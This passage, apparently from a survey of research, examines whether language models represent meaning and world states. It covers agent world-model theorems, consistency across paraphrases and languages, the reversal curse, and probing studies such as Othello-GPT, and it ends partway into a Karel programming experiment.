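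In the box world, sharing slots between languages saves work after reading. A model with separate machinery for English and Italian could use five slots for each language, and learning to read Italian would take the same 15 rules either way, but the model would have to duplicate whatever it does next. Suppose it also has to say which box is empty, which objects are together, and how many moves it would take to gather everything in one box. With shared slots it needs three procedures, one for each question, instead of three for each language. The more a system does with the content of a text, the more it gains by sharing. Sharing should also help with languages that have little training text, because the model can apply procedures it has learnt from other languages.

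However, this saving would not favour a shared code over an English pivot. If English is the hub, 198 mappings connect it to the other 99 languages, which is practically the same saving. The hub also does not have to represent meaning, since METALS and CETA in the 1960s shared only syntax.

The figure of 9,900 pairs also overstates what a network would have to learn without a shared representation. Few people need translations between most of these pairs, and a model could do badly at the rare ones with little effect on its average score in training. Training rewards accurate prediction and doesn't directly penalize a network with spare weights for doing the same thing twice. Sharing also has a drawback, since a hub has to preserve every distinction that any of its languages needs. A model might therefore share a good deal between French and Italian, but much less between either of them and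 a language that is rare in its training data.

### A theorem about agents

More recent work on agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals, tries to show that some abilities do require an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that counts against his view.

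They describe an environment by its transition probabilities. P_ss'(a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities, so it covers how the environment changes as well as what state it is in. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
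- The agent sees the state fully and doesn't choose at random.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is the failure rate.

For n greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

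|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot tries to put a key in box 2, and succeeds 70% of the time. If the robot is a perfect agent for goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.065. If it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.9, the bound rises to about 0.2. With 10,001 subgoals and the same δ, the bound falls to about 0.02. The choices of an agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore reflect the environment accurately, even if the agent usually fails. Rare events are an exception, because an imperfect agent need not have learnt much about them.

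To obtain the estimate, an investigator gives the agent a series of either-or goals. The robot must try to put the key in the box 100 times, returning to the starting state after each attempt, and must succeed either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action shows which outcome it is aiming for. A good agent aims for more than 50 successes when r is 50, and for at most 90 when r is 90. As the investigator raises r, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which here is 70. Dividing by 100 gives the estimate of 0.7. The investigator needs access only to the agent's choices, not to its hidden states.

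Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about the failure rate. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became capable of longer goals. This suggests the assumption is stronger than necessary, at least in small environments.

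### Randomness and hidden states of the world

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. Agents may now choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that tosses a coin between the two outcomes achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. With n attempts, the new bound is

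|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

For the robot and the key, with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, this gives about 0.08. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the investigator can compare just two sequences, one in which the key goes in several times in a row and one in which it repeatedly fails to go in. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n.

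The other extension covers agents that can't fully see the state of their environment. Surprisingly, the result holds even if all the states look the same and the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the agent doesn't need to find its way around to achieve the goals in the proof. It can move at random until it reaches the right state, because success doesn't depend on how long it takes. Its only informed decision is the first one, about which of the two outcomes is more likely. The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without its choices revealing the transition probabilities.

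### Recoverable from choices, stored inside

A model that an investigator can reconstruct from an agent's choices need not be an internal state that the agent uses. The theorem depends only on which actions the agent chooses, so it also applies to a table. A large enough table in Block's style could list an action for every goal and situation, and the investigator would get the 0.7 from it in the same way. But the table has no entry for how often the key goes in. The investigator works out that number by comparing the entries for about a hundred either-or goals.

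Richens and colleagues write that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), but not that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. They add that the agent's internal activity must also encode the model, since the agent's choices depend on that activity. The activity does encode the model, but only in the same weak sense in which hidden states contain everything that follows from a text.

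The ability to extract a world model from an agent is not, by itself, evidence against a table. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition probability, and a fairly small table of opening choices could cover those. The size argument rules out only a table that answers every possible goal, because the number of goals grows enormously with n.

### Does the theorem apply to a text predictor?

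A language model trained to predict the next token looks like what Richens and colleagues call a myopic agent, one that is good only at goals that its next action settles. They proved that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to achieve its immediate goal, not whether the chance is 60% or 95%.

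The comparison is inexact, however, because a language model computes a probability for every token, which gives an investigator more information than a single choice would. Predicting the next token can also require information about a larger situation, as with *nel* and *nella* in the Italian translation of Bar-Hillel's sentence. The result about myopic agents therefore means only that we can't use the main theorem to show that a text predictor has a world model, and doesn't show that the predictor lacks one.

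A more basic difficulty is deciding what the environment would be. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the transitions are trivial, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. A model of that environment would contain nothing about keys and boxes. The environment would also violate one of the theorem's assumptions, because a text that only gets longer can never return to an earlier state. The state could instead be the situation the text describes, but the original theorem assumes that the agent can see the state, and a reader has to work it out from the words. The extension to hidden states helps only if the goals are about the situation itself, but a text predictor is trained to match text.

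A chatbot that moves real or simulated objects on request is closer to the agents in the theorem, because its actions change where the objects are and its goals concern those locations. If it could reliably carry out long sequences of requests, its choices would reveal how likely each move is to succeed. But they would not show whether the same request in English and in Italian puts it into the same internal state.

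## Testing a system through its inputs and outputs alone

Anyone who can type into a language system can test it by asking the same question in two forms and comparing the answers. If the system works from the meaning of a text, the answers should agree. This test is the easiest to run but also the weakest, because the answers can agree even if the system has no shared representation of meaning, and a system that has one can still give different answers.

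### The same question in other words

The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" name the same planet. A person who knows this will give the same answers about both. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, turned this into a test. They had a model answer an English question, then paraphrase the question or translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and answer the new version. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers match, whether or not they are correct. If the model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and *Marrakesch* in German, it is wrong but consistent. Because the model writes its own paraphrases and translations, a mismatch can't be attributed to the experimenters' judgment of which sentences mean the same.

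The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, its answers before and after an English paraphrase matched only 61.5% of the time. Some of the mismatch is chance, since the model picks tokens partly at random, but two runs of the identical question matched 88.9% of the time. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the English and German answers matched 51.2% of the time. Poor translation explains little of this, because keeping only the best translations hardly changed the results. The model was also usually more accurate about a country's writers and companies when the question was in that country's language, which suggests that its knowledge of these facts was partly tied to the language in which it learned them.

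Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, with randomness switched off. Rewording changed whether the answer was right for up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and the subject. Average accuracy doesn't show this, because gains and losses cancel out. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% right in the original wording and 93.6% when its most common answer across all wordings was counted. *FormInv* (2026), which rewords mathematical theorems, reports consistency ranging from 54.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.5% for DeepSeek V3. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

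Two sentences seldom mean exactly the same thing, which limits how much a mismatch can prove. Wahle (2025) notes in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are interchangeable in many conversations but not all. Faghih and colleagues checked about 1,250 of their pairs with human judges, who accepted 92–98%, so bad paraphrases can't account for most of the larger mismatch rates. They also found that a model that fails on one wording often succeeds on another, in which case it may well contain the answer but fail to retrieve it.

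Models are also often inconsistent across languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate but often still uneven. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions of local interest for each of 31 languages and asked models the non-English questions in both the original language and English. When the best models answered a question correctly in at least one of the two languages, they answered it correctly in both only 46% of the time.

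The observed overlap of 46% is higher than chance would produce but well below the maximum possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of those best models, averaged about 34% in the original languages and about 28% in English. If its successes in the two had been independent, the overlap would have been roughly 18%. The difference in accuracy alone would have capped it at roughly 82%.

### When disagreement is only noise

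A model that has the same information in two languages can still give different answers if it is less sure in one of them. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It was founded in 1992, and Wikipedia has an article about it only in Hindi. The model answered correctly and confidently in Hindi. Its answers in other languages varied widely but centred on the right year, which suggests that it could access the fact from those languages too.

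This can make a model's answers in two languages disagree more than half the time. Suppose a model answering in Hindi gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and each of ten wrong answers with probability 0.01. In Hebrew it ranks the answers in the same order, but the gaps between their scores are half as large, so the right answer has a probability of about 0.49 and each wrong one about 0.05. One Hindi answer and one Hebrew answer would then match only about 44% of the time. But if the investigator asks ten times in each language and takes the most common answer, the results will nearly always match.

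Piratla and colleagues ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-5. As they pooled more answers, the answers in different languages became more alike. They estimate that on 90–95% of questions the remaining difference was noise rather than a different belief. This estimate could be somewhat high for free-text answers, because it relies on a numerical measure of similarity that might score two different names as close. Still, a single mismatch between languages is weak evidence that a model keeps separate knowledge for each one.

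Switching off the randomness doesn't solve this. When the software always took the most probable token, Gemini answered 1986 every time, whereas its answers with randomness on averaged 1991.7. Faghih and colleagues ran their paraphrase tests without randomness, so some of the reversals they found may have occurred where two answers were almost equally probable.

### How much agreement is more than chance

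A high rate of agreement can mislead as well. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, and is right 80% of the time in English and 70% in Italian. If its errors in the two languages are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the expected agreement is

0.8 × 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58.

If the observed agreement is 75%, the excess over chance is 17 percentage points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that divides such an excess by the largest excess that perfect agreement would allow:

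κ = (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40.

On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model can't reach 1 because accuracies of 80% and 70% limit agreement to 90%, which gives a κ of about 0.76.

Two unconnected systems could produce most of an excess of 0.40 if they found the same questions hard, so the excess alone doesn't show that English and Italian share something inside the model. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are so easy that both systems always get them right. On the other 40, the English system is right half the time and the Italian one a quarter of the time, which is what guessing would give. Their overall accuracies are then 80% and 70%. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, the systems give the same answer to 70% of all questions, and κ is 0.29.

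Hard questions also tend to have a tempting wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. If the English and Italian systems chose the same wrong answer that often when both were wrong, their overall agreement would rise to 74% and κ to 0.38. Separate models share no hidden state, so agreement this far above chance doesn't require one. As Kim and colleagues mention, the models may have learnt similar representations from similar training data, but we would expect the same of separate English and Italian machinery inside a single model.

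Ohmer and colleagues argue that consistent wrong answers are better evidence than consistent right ones. A model can learn a true fact independently from English and from German text, but it is less likely to find the same mistake in both. GPT-3.5 was less consistent when it was wrong, which suggests that it had learnt some of its matching right answers separately in each language. Kim and colleagues' result weakens the argument, since some mistakes are natural ones, so the argument works best for mistakes that other models don't make. An investigator could measure how often a model's English and Italian errors match, and count only the agreement beyond that found between two different models, one answering in English and the other in Italian.

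Comparisons of consistency should also hold accuracy fixed, because a model that is always right is always consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) does this by sorting pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right. Developers can also train a model specifically to raise its consistency score. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that raised consistency most did not carry over to answers in the model's own words.

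### Translation without translated text

*Testing "True" Language Understanding in LLMs*, a forum post by an engineering student, proposes a test that is harder to pass by luck. The experimenter invents two languages that express the same small set of concepts in unrelated words, and trains a model on texts in both but never on a translation. In the post's example, a red circle is "zix-kol" in one language and "nare-tup" in the other. The student argues that a model that translates between the languages must have connected each phrase to the concept, since it has no dictionary to match the phrases directly.

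Text alone may not determine the right translation. Suppose two languages each have words for three colours and three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common in both. Swapping the words for red and blue throughout one language then leaves its statistics unchanged. There are 3! × 3! = 36 ways to match the colour words and the shape words, or 72 if the learner doesn't know which words are the colours. The texts fit all of these equally well, so a learner could only guess, however well it understood colour and shape.

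The texts need some irregularity that favours one matching between the languages over the others. For example, yellow things might often be round in both languages, or one colour might be much rarer than the others. A learner can then match the languages by comparing patterns, but that is the kind of statistical matching the student wanted to exclude. This isn't a problem for someone who thinks that the pattern of relations among words is a large part of their meaning, but for everyone else, success leaves open whether the model connected the words to concepts or only to each other.

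Real languages are irregular enough for this to work. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) trained a network on English and French text without any translated sentences. It started with a rough word-for-word dictionary that another program had derived by matching the statistics of the two vocabularies. The network then learned to restore scrambled sentences and to recover original sentences from its own imperfect translations. It scored 32.8 on short picture captions and 15.1 on news using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also trained the network to make its English and French hidden states indistinguishable, so the result doesn't show whether a network would develop a shared code without that training.

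The method depends on the two vocabularies having a similar statistical structure. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) found that a standard way of aligning them worked well for English and Spanish but failed almost completely for English with Estonian or Finnish. Someone fluent in both languages would have no such trouble, so the failure suggests that the program was matching patterns of use.

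A reply to the forum post suggested that Google's multilingual system, which Johnson, Schuster and colleagues described in 2017, had already passed the test. The system was trained to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, and could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. But its training data did include translated sentences, though none between Portuguese and Spanish. It could have used English as a pivot inside the network, and its direct translations were worse than those it produced by translating into English first.

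Large language models translate well after training mostly on ordinary text, so they seem to pass a much larger version of the test, but that text contains many translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found more than 30 million translation pairs, covering at least 44 languages, in the training data of Google's PaLM. Smaller models trained without such material translated considerably worse, though the effect shrank as model size increased. A clean test would therefore need an invented language or complete control over the training data.

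### Whether the answers describe one world

A system's answers can each be right and still not fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always produced legal turns, so by the usual standard of next-token prediction they had learnt the city's layout.

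The stricter test uses Myhill-Nerode classes, each of which groups together all texts that allow the same correct continuations. Two partial journeys that have reached the same junction and have the same destination belong to one class, so the model should accept the same further directions after both. A model accepts a turn if it gives that turn more than some minimum probability. When two journeys have reached different junctions, the directions the model accepts should differ, and the differences should match those between the correct continuations. Both measures need only the model's output probabilities.

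A model trained on shortest routes treated equivalent journeys alike in only about a tenth of the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that its directions implied, they found streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. Vafa told MIT's news service that closing 1% of the streets cut the model's success from nearly 100% to 67%. A model trained on random drives did far better. It treated about half of the equivalent pairs alike and told nearly all the different junctions apart. This fits the reasoning about compact rules. Shortest routes use the same main roads repeatedly, so a model can predict them well without most of the map.

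The measure is strict: one wrongly rejected continuation fails a pair, so a rough but useful map could score badly. The networks were also small and trained only on directions. Vafa and colleagues also tested larger language models, including GPT-4, on seating puzzles. Several nearly always solved puzzles with only one possible solution, but they often treated two equivalent descriptions of a partial seating plan differently.

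A second test examines what a model learns most easily. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted their future positions almost perfectly. They then trained it briefly on a new task, the force acting on each planet. A model that had found Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples, since the force depends simply on the masses and the distance:

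F = G m₁m₂ / r².

The forces the model produced followed formulas that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The test requires access to the model's training as well as its outputs, so ordinary users of a commercial model usually can't run it.

The result shows that the model's predictions did not depend on Newton's law in a form it could readily reuse, but the model may still have represented something about planets. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them by a force, and a network with an excellent geometric description would fail this test in much the same way. The investigator has to choose which world model to test for, and a failure is evidence only against that one.

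### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) looked for models that can state a concept but can't use it. Exams can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain what a haiku is, for example, can usually recognise one. If a model's mistakes don't follow the human pattern, a correct explanation is much weaker evidence that the model can use the concept.

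"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rate was 0.55 at classifying examples and 0.40 at both producing and editing them. On this scale 0 means no errors and 1 means chance, so a rate of 0.55 on a yes-or-no classification means that about 72% of the answers were right.

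The experimenters also had a model write either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then asked it separately whether what it had written was an example. If its answer contradicts what it set out to write, the model is inconsistent, whatever the true answer. On a similar scale, GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.64, not far from chance, while some models trained to reason at length before answering scored close to 0.

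There are good objections to reading these numbers as proof of hollow understanding. People, including game theory students, also misapply concepts they can define, so showing that the pattern is peculiar to models would require human results on the same tasks. Some of the literary tasks depend on rhyme or syllable counts, and a model that reads tokens has poor access to sounds, so its mistakes there may not come from misunderstanding the concept. The models tested are also old, and the reasoning models' low scores (lower is better) suggest that part of the problem was answering too quickly.

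Despite these objections, we can still conclude, more narrowly, that a model can have a definition available without using the same information to sort examples. Harding's requirement that a system use what it represents therefore has to be tested separately for each task, because a fluent explanation doesn't show that the model uses the information in other tasks.

### Facts that work in only one direction

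*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a related failure in models trained on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could say what Uriah Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave his name no higher a probability than a random name. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

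This failure seems to be strong evidence that training does not store a representation of the fact itself, since the two sentences describe one relation between the same two things. If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models answer the reversed question without difficulty. A model may therefore represent the meaning of a text while reading it, but store what it learnt from similar texts in a form that works in one direction. People have a mild version of the same problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

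By 2026, the reversal curse seems to come from how most models are trained rather than from language models as such. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced it in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training on text with the word order reversed. LLaDA, from Nie, Zhu and colleagues' *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, and it did better than GPT-4o at supplying the earlier line of a poem from the later one. Reverse training changes the data and LLaDA changes the objective, but most large models still learn by predicting the next token. The original questions about celebrities are no longer much use for testing new models, because discussion of the paper that introduced them put many of the reversed answers on the web.

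### What the outputs leave out

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski argues that what matters most is how a system produced its output, which none of these tests reveal. He is criticizing a 2023 report in which Microsoft researchers concluded from GPT-4's answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Psychologists can infer a lot from a child's success on a test because they know that a child's brain resembles an adult's. Nobody has that background knowledge about a language model, so the same success supports a weaker conclusion.

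Grzankowski's best example comes from a small model. When a sentence says that John and Mary went to the shops and breaks off as John hands a bottle of milk to somebody, GPT-2 Small supplies "Mary", as a person would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how it does so. Some parts of the network detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process. A competent speaker would use the fact that John is doing the giving and that people seldom give things to themselves.

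One can accept this and still think he underrates outside tests. He also tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see, and found that it succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer. They established that it was reading people's unintended movements without examining its brain.

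An investigator can test GPT-2's rule in the same way. After "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so his friend gave a bottle of milk to", the right name is "John", but a system that only removes repeated names would return "Mary". Swapping the pen and the inkstand tests for reliance on neighbouring words, and new stories test for stored answers. A model that passes one of these tests can't be relying on that shortcut alone. The main limitation is that an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs has to think of a shortcut before testing for it, whereas Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's by examining the inside of the model.

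## Reading meaning from the hidden states

Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can use a probe to look directly for a representation of the situation a text describes, instead of inferring one from the model's answers. The probe may be computing the situation itself, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the controls.

### How to train a probe

In the stories about five objects and three boxes, for example, the investigator chooses a property, such as which box the coin is in at the end, and writes a program that computes the right answer for any story. The investigator then runs the language model on several thousand stories and saves the hidden state at the last token of each, at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe has a vector w_k and a number b_k for each box k. It gives that box the score w_k · h + b_k, where h is the hidden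 state, and turns the scores into probabilities by the same formula a language model uses for tokens. Training adjusts the vectors and numbers to minimize the average of −log p(correct box). A non-linear probe adds one or more layers of its own. It can detect combinations of features that a linear probe misses, but it can also do more of the computing itself.

The investigator tests the probe on stories outside its training set and compares the score with a sensible baseline. In a ten-sentence story, there is an 11% chance that no sentence mentions the coin, so it stays in box 1. A probe that ignored the hidden state and always answered "box 1" would be right about 40% of the time, rather than a third. It also helps if the test stories differ in kind from the training stories, such as by being longer, since a probe can score well on new stories by relying on a quirk that all the investigator's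 stories share.

### Random labels, untrained networks and the words alone

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Pen" might get tag 17 in every sentence. No regularity of English helps with such tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

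- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the second can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the second probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

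A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is too generous in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that had ELMo's word vectors but random weights everywhere else. Although this network had learnt nothing about how context affects a word, the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 96.6% and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. An investigator therefore still needs the untrained network as a separate control.

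Researchers have also objected to the random labels themselves. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that the real tag of "love" depends on the sentence, while its random tag is always the same, so the control task is unlike language and suits a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a random task. Hidden states usually reveal which word they belong to, which is all the task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for the effort of extracting the labels as well as the final accuracy.

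A control for a probe works best when it preserves the specific shortcut the probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the position effect but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

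When probing for a world state, the investigator should also train a similar probe on the words alone. A linear probe given only which sentences a box story contains cannot determine which of two sentences about the coin came last. If a probe on the hidden states does no better than the one on the words, the network has added nothing that the probe can detect.

### Beakers, chests and keys

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for information about the states of objects in two transformers, BART and T5. Both have an encoder, which reads the whole text before the model writes anything, so a hidden state near the beginning can reflect what happens later. Some of the texts came from Alchemy, where each text lists the contents of some beakers of coloured liquid and then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them.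 The others came from TextWorld, a text adventure game in which a player moves about a room, opening chests and picking up keys. The researchers trained the models further to continue these texts, then froze them.

Their probe was linear. To find out what the first beaker contained at the end, it took the hidden states at that beaker's opening description, "the first beaker has 2 green", and compared them with the model's own encoding of each possible statement about the beaker. These are the results for T5, as percentages of cases in which every fact was right:

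| | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: all beakers | TextWorld: one object or pair | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probe clearly found information that the untrained network lacked, but the Alchemy result is modest. Most beakers end as they began, and the probe closed only about a third of the gap between assuming no change and getting every beaker right. Most of the advantage came from the models' original training on ordinary text. T5 with no further training on Alchemy scored 74.1% per beaker, while a network trained only on Alchemy scored 62.8%.

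The researchers also tried to read each object's state from the model's representations of words about a different object. In Alchemy, the representations of words describing one beaker contained almost no information about another. In TextWorld, the state of a chest was nearly as easy to read from the mention of a key as from the mention of the chest, so the information was spread across words for different objects.

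They then tested whether the model uses this information. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. In the model's hidden states for the first text, they replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the other text, a method called activation patching. The model had read no text that corresponds to this mixture, but if the hidden states represent the beakers, the mixture should represent both as empty. After the replacement, 75.4% of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts. BART rose to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%.

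This is good evidence that the replaced states affect the output, but weaker evidence that they represent emptiness. Continuations counted as acceptable if they didn't drain, pour or mix anything involving an empty beaker, so a state that meant only "leave this beaker alone" would have had the same effect. Changing a beaker's colour or amount would test the content more closely. Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that they did not establish whether the models' wrong continuations come from errors in the represented state.

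### A board learnt from lists of moves

In the best-known study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" records where discs were placed but not their current colours, which depend on later moves.

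The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The tokens had no built-in relation to each other, so nothing marked B4 and C4 as neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02% on the ordinary test games.

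For each of the 64 squares, a probe predicted whether it was empty, black or white. Non-linear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, and about 26% of the time on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the hidden states represented the board in a non-linear form, which left some room to suspect that the probes were reconstructing the board themselves.

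They then edited the board. Training a probe means changing the probe until it gives the right answer, and they reversed this by holding the probe fixed and changing the hidden state x until the probe reported a disc of the other colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α is the size of the step. They did this at five successive layers, because the later layers also draw on unedited states. In one example, the network restored the disc's original colour in the very next layer. If the new board had N legal moves, the researchers compared the network's N most probable moves with them and counted both illegal moves included and legal ones left out. The edits brought the average number of errors down from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A stored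 association between games and moves could hardly produce this, since no game in the training data leads to such a board.

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for colour would have to reverse its answer after every move, which it can't do. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, and these were up to 99.6% accurate. Investigators could also choose the wrong categories when studying language, if a model divides up meanings differently from a dictionary.

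Editing is much simpler with linear probes. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02. Baldwin (2024) retrained such probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reports nearly perfect edits.

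### Changing what the instructions mean

Random labels can't show whether a probe infers the situation from a stored copy of the text, because they remove the connection between the two. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) introduces a control that changes this connection instead of removing it.

The experiment used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid, simplified to five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each training text showed five grids before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The texts never showed the robot's positions in between. After training on 500,000 such texts, a transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

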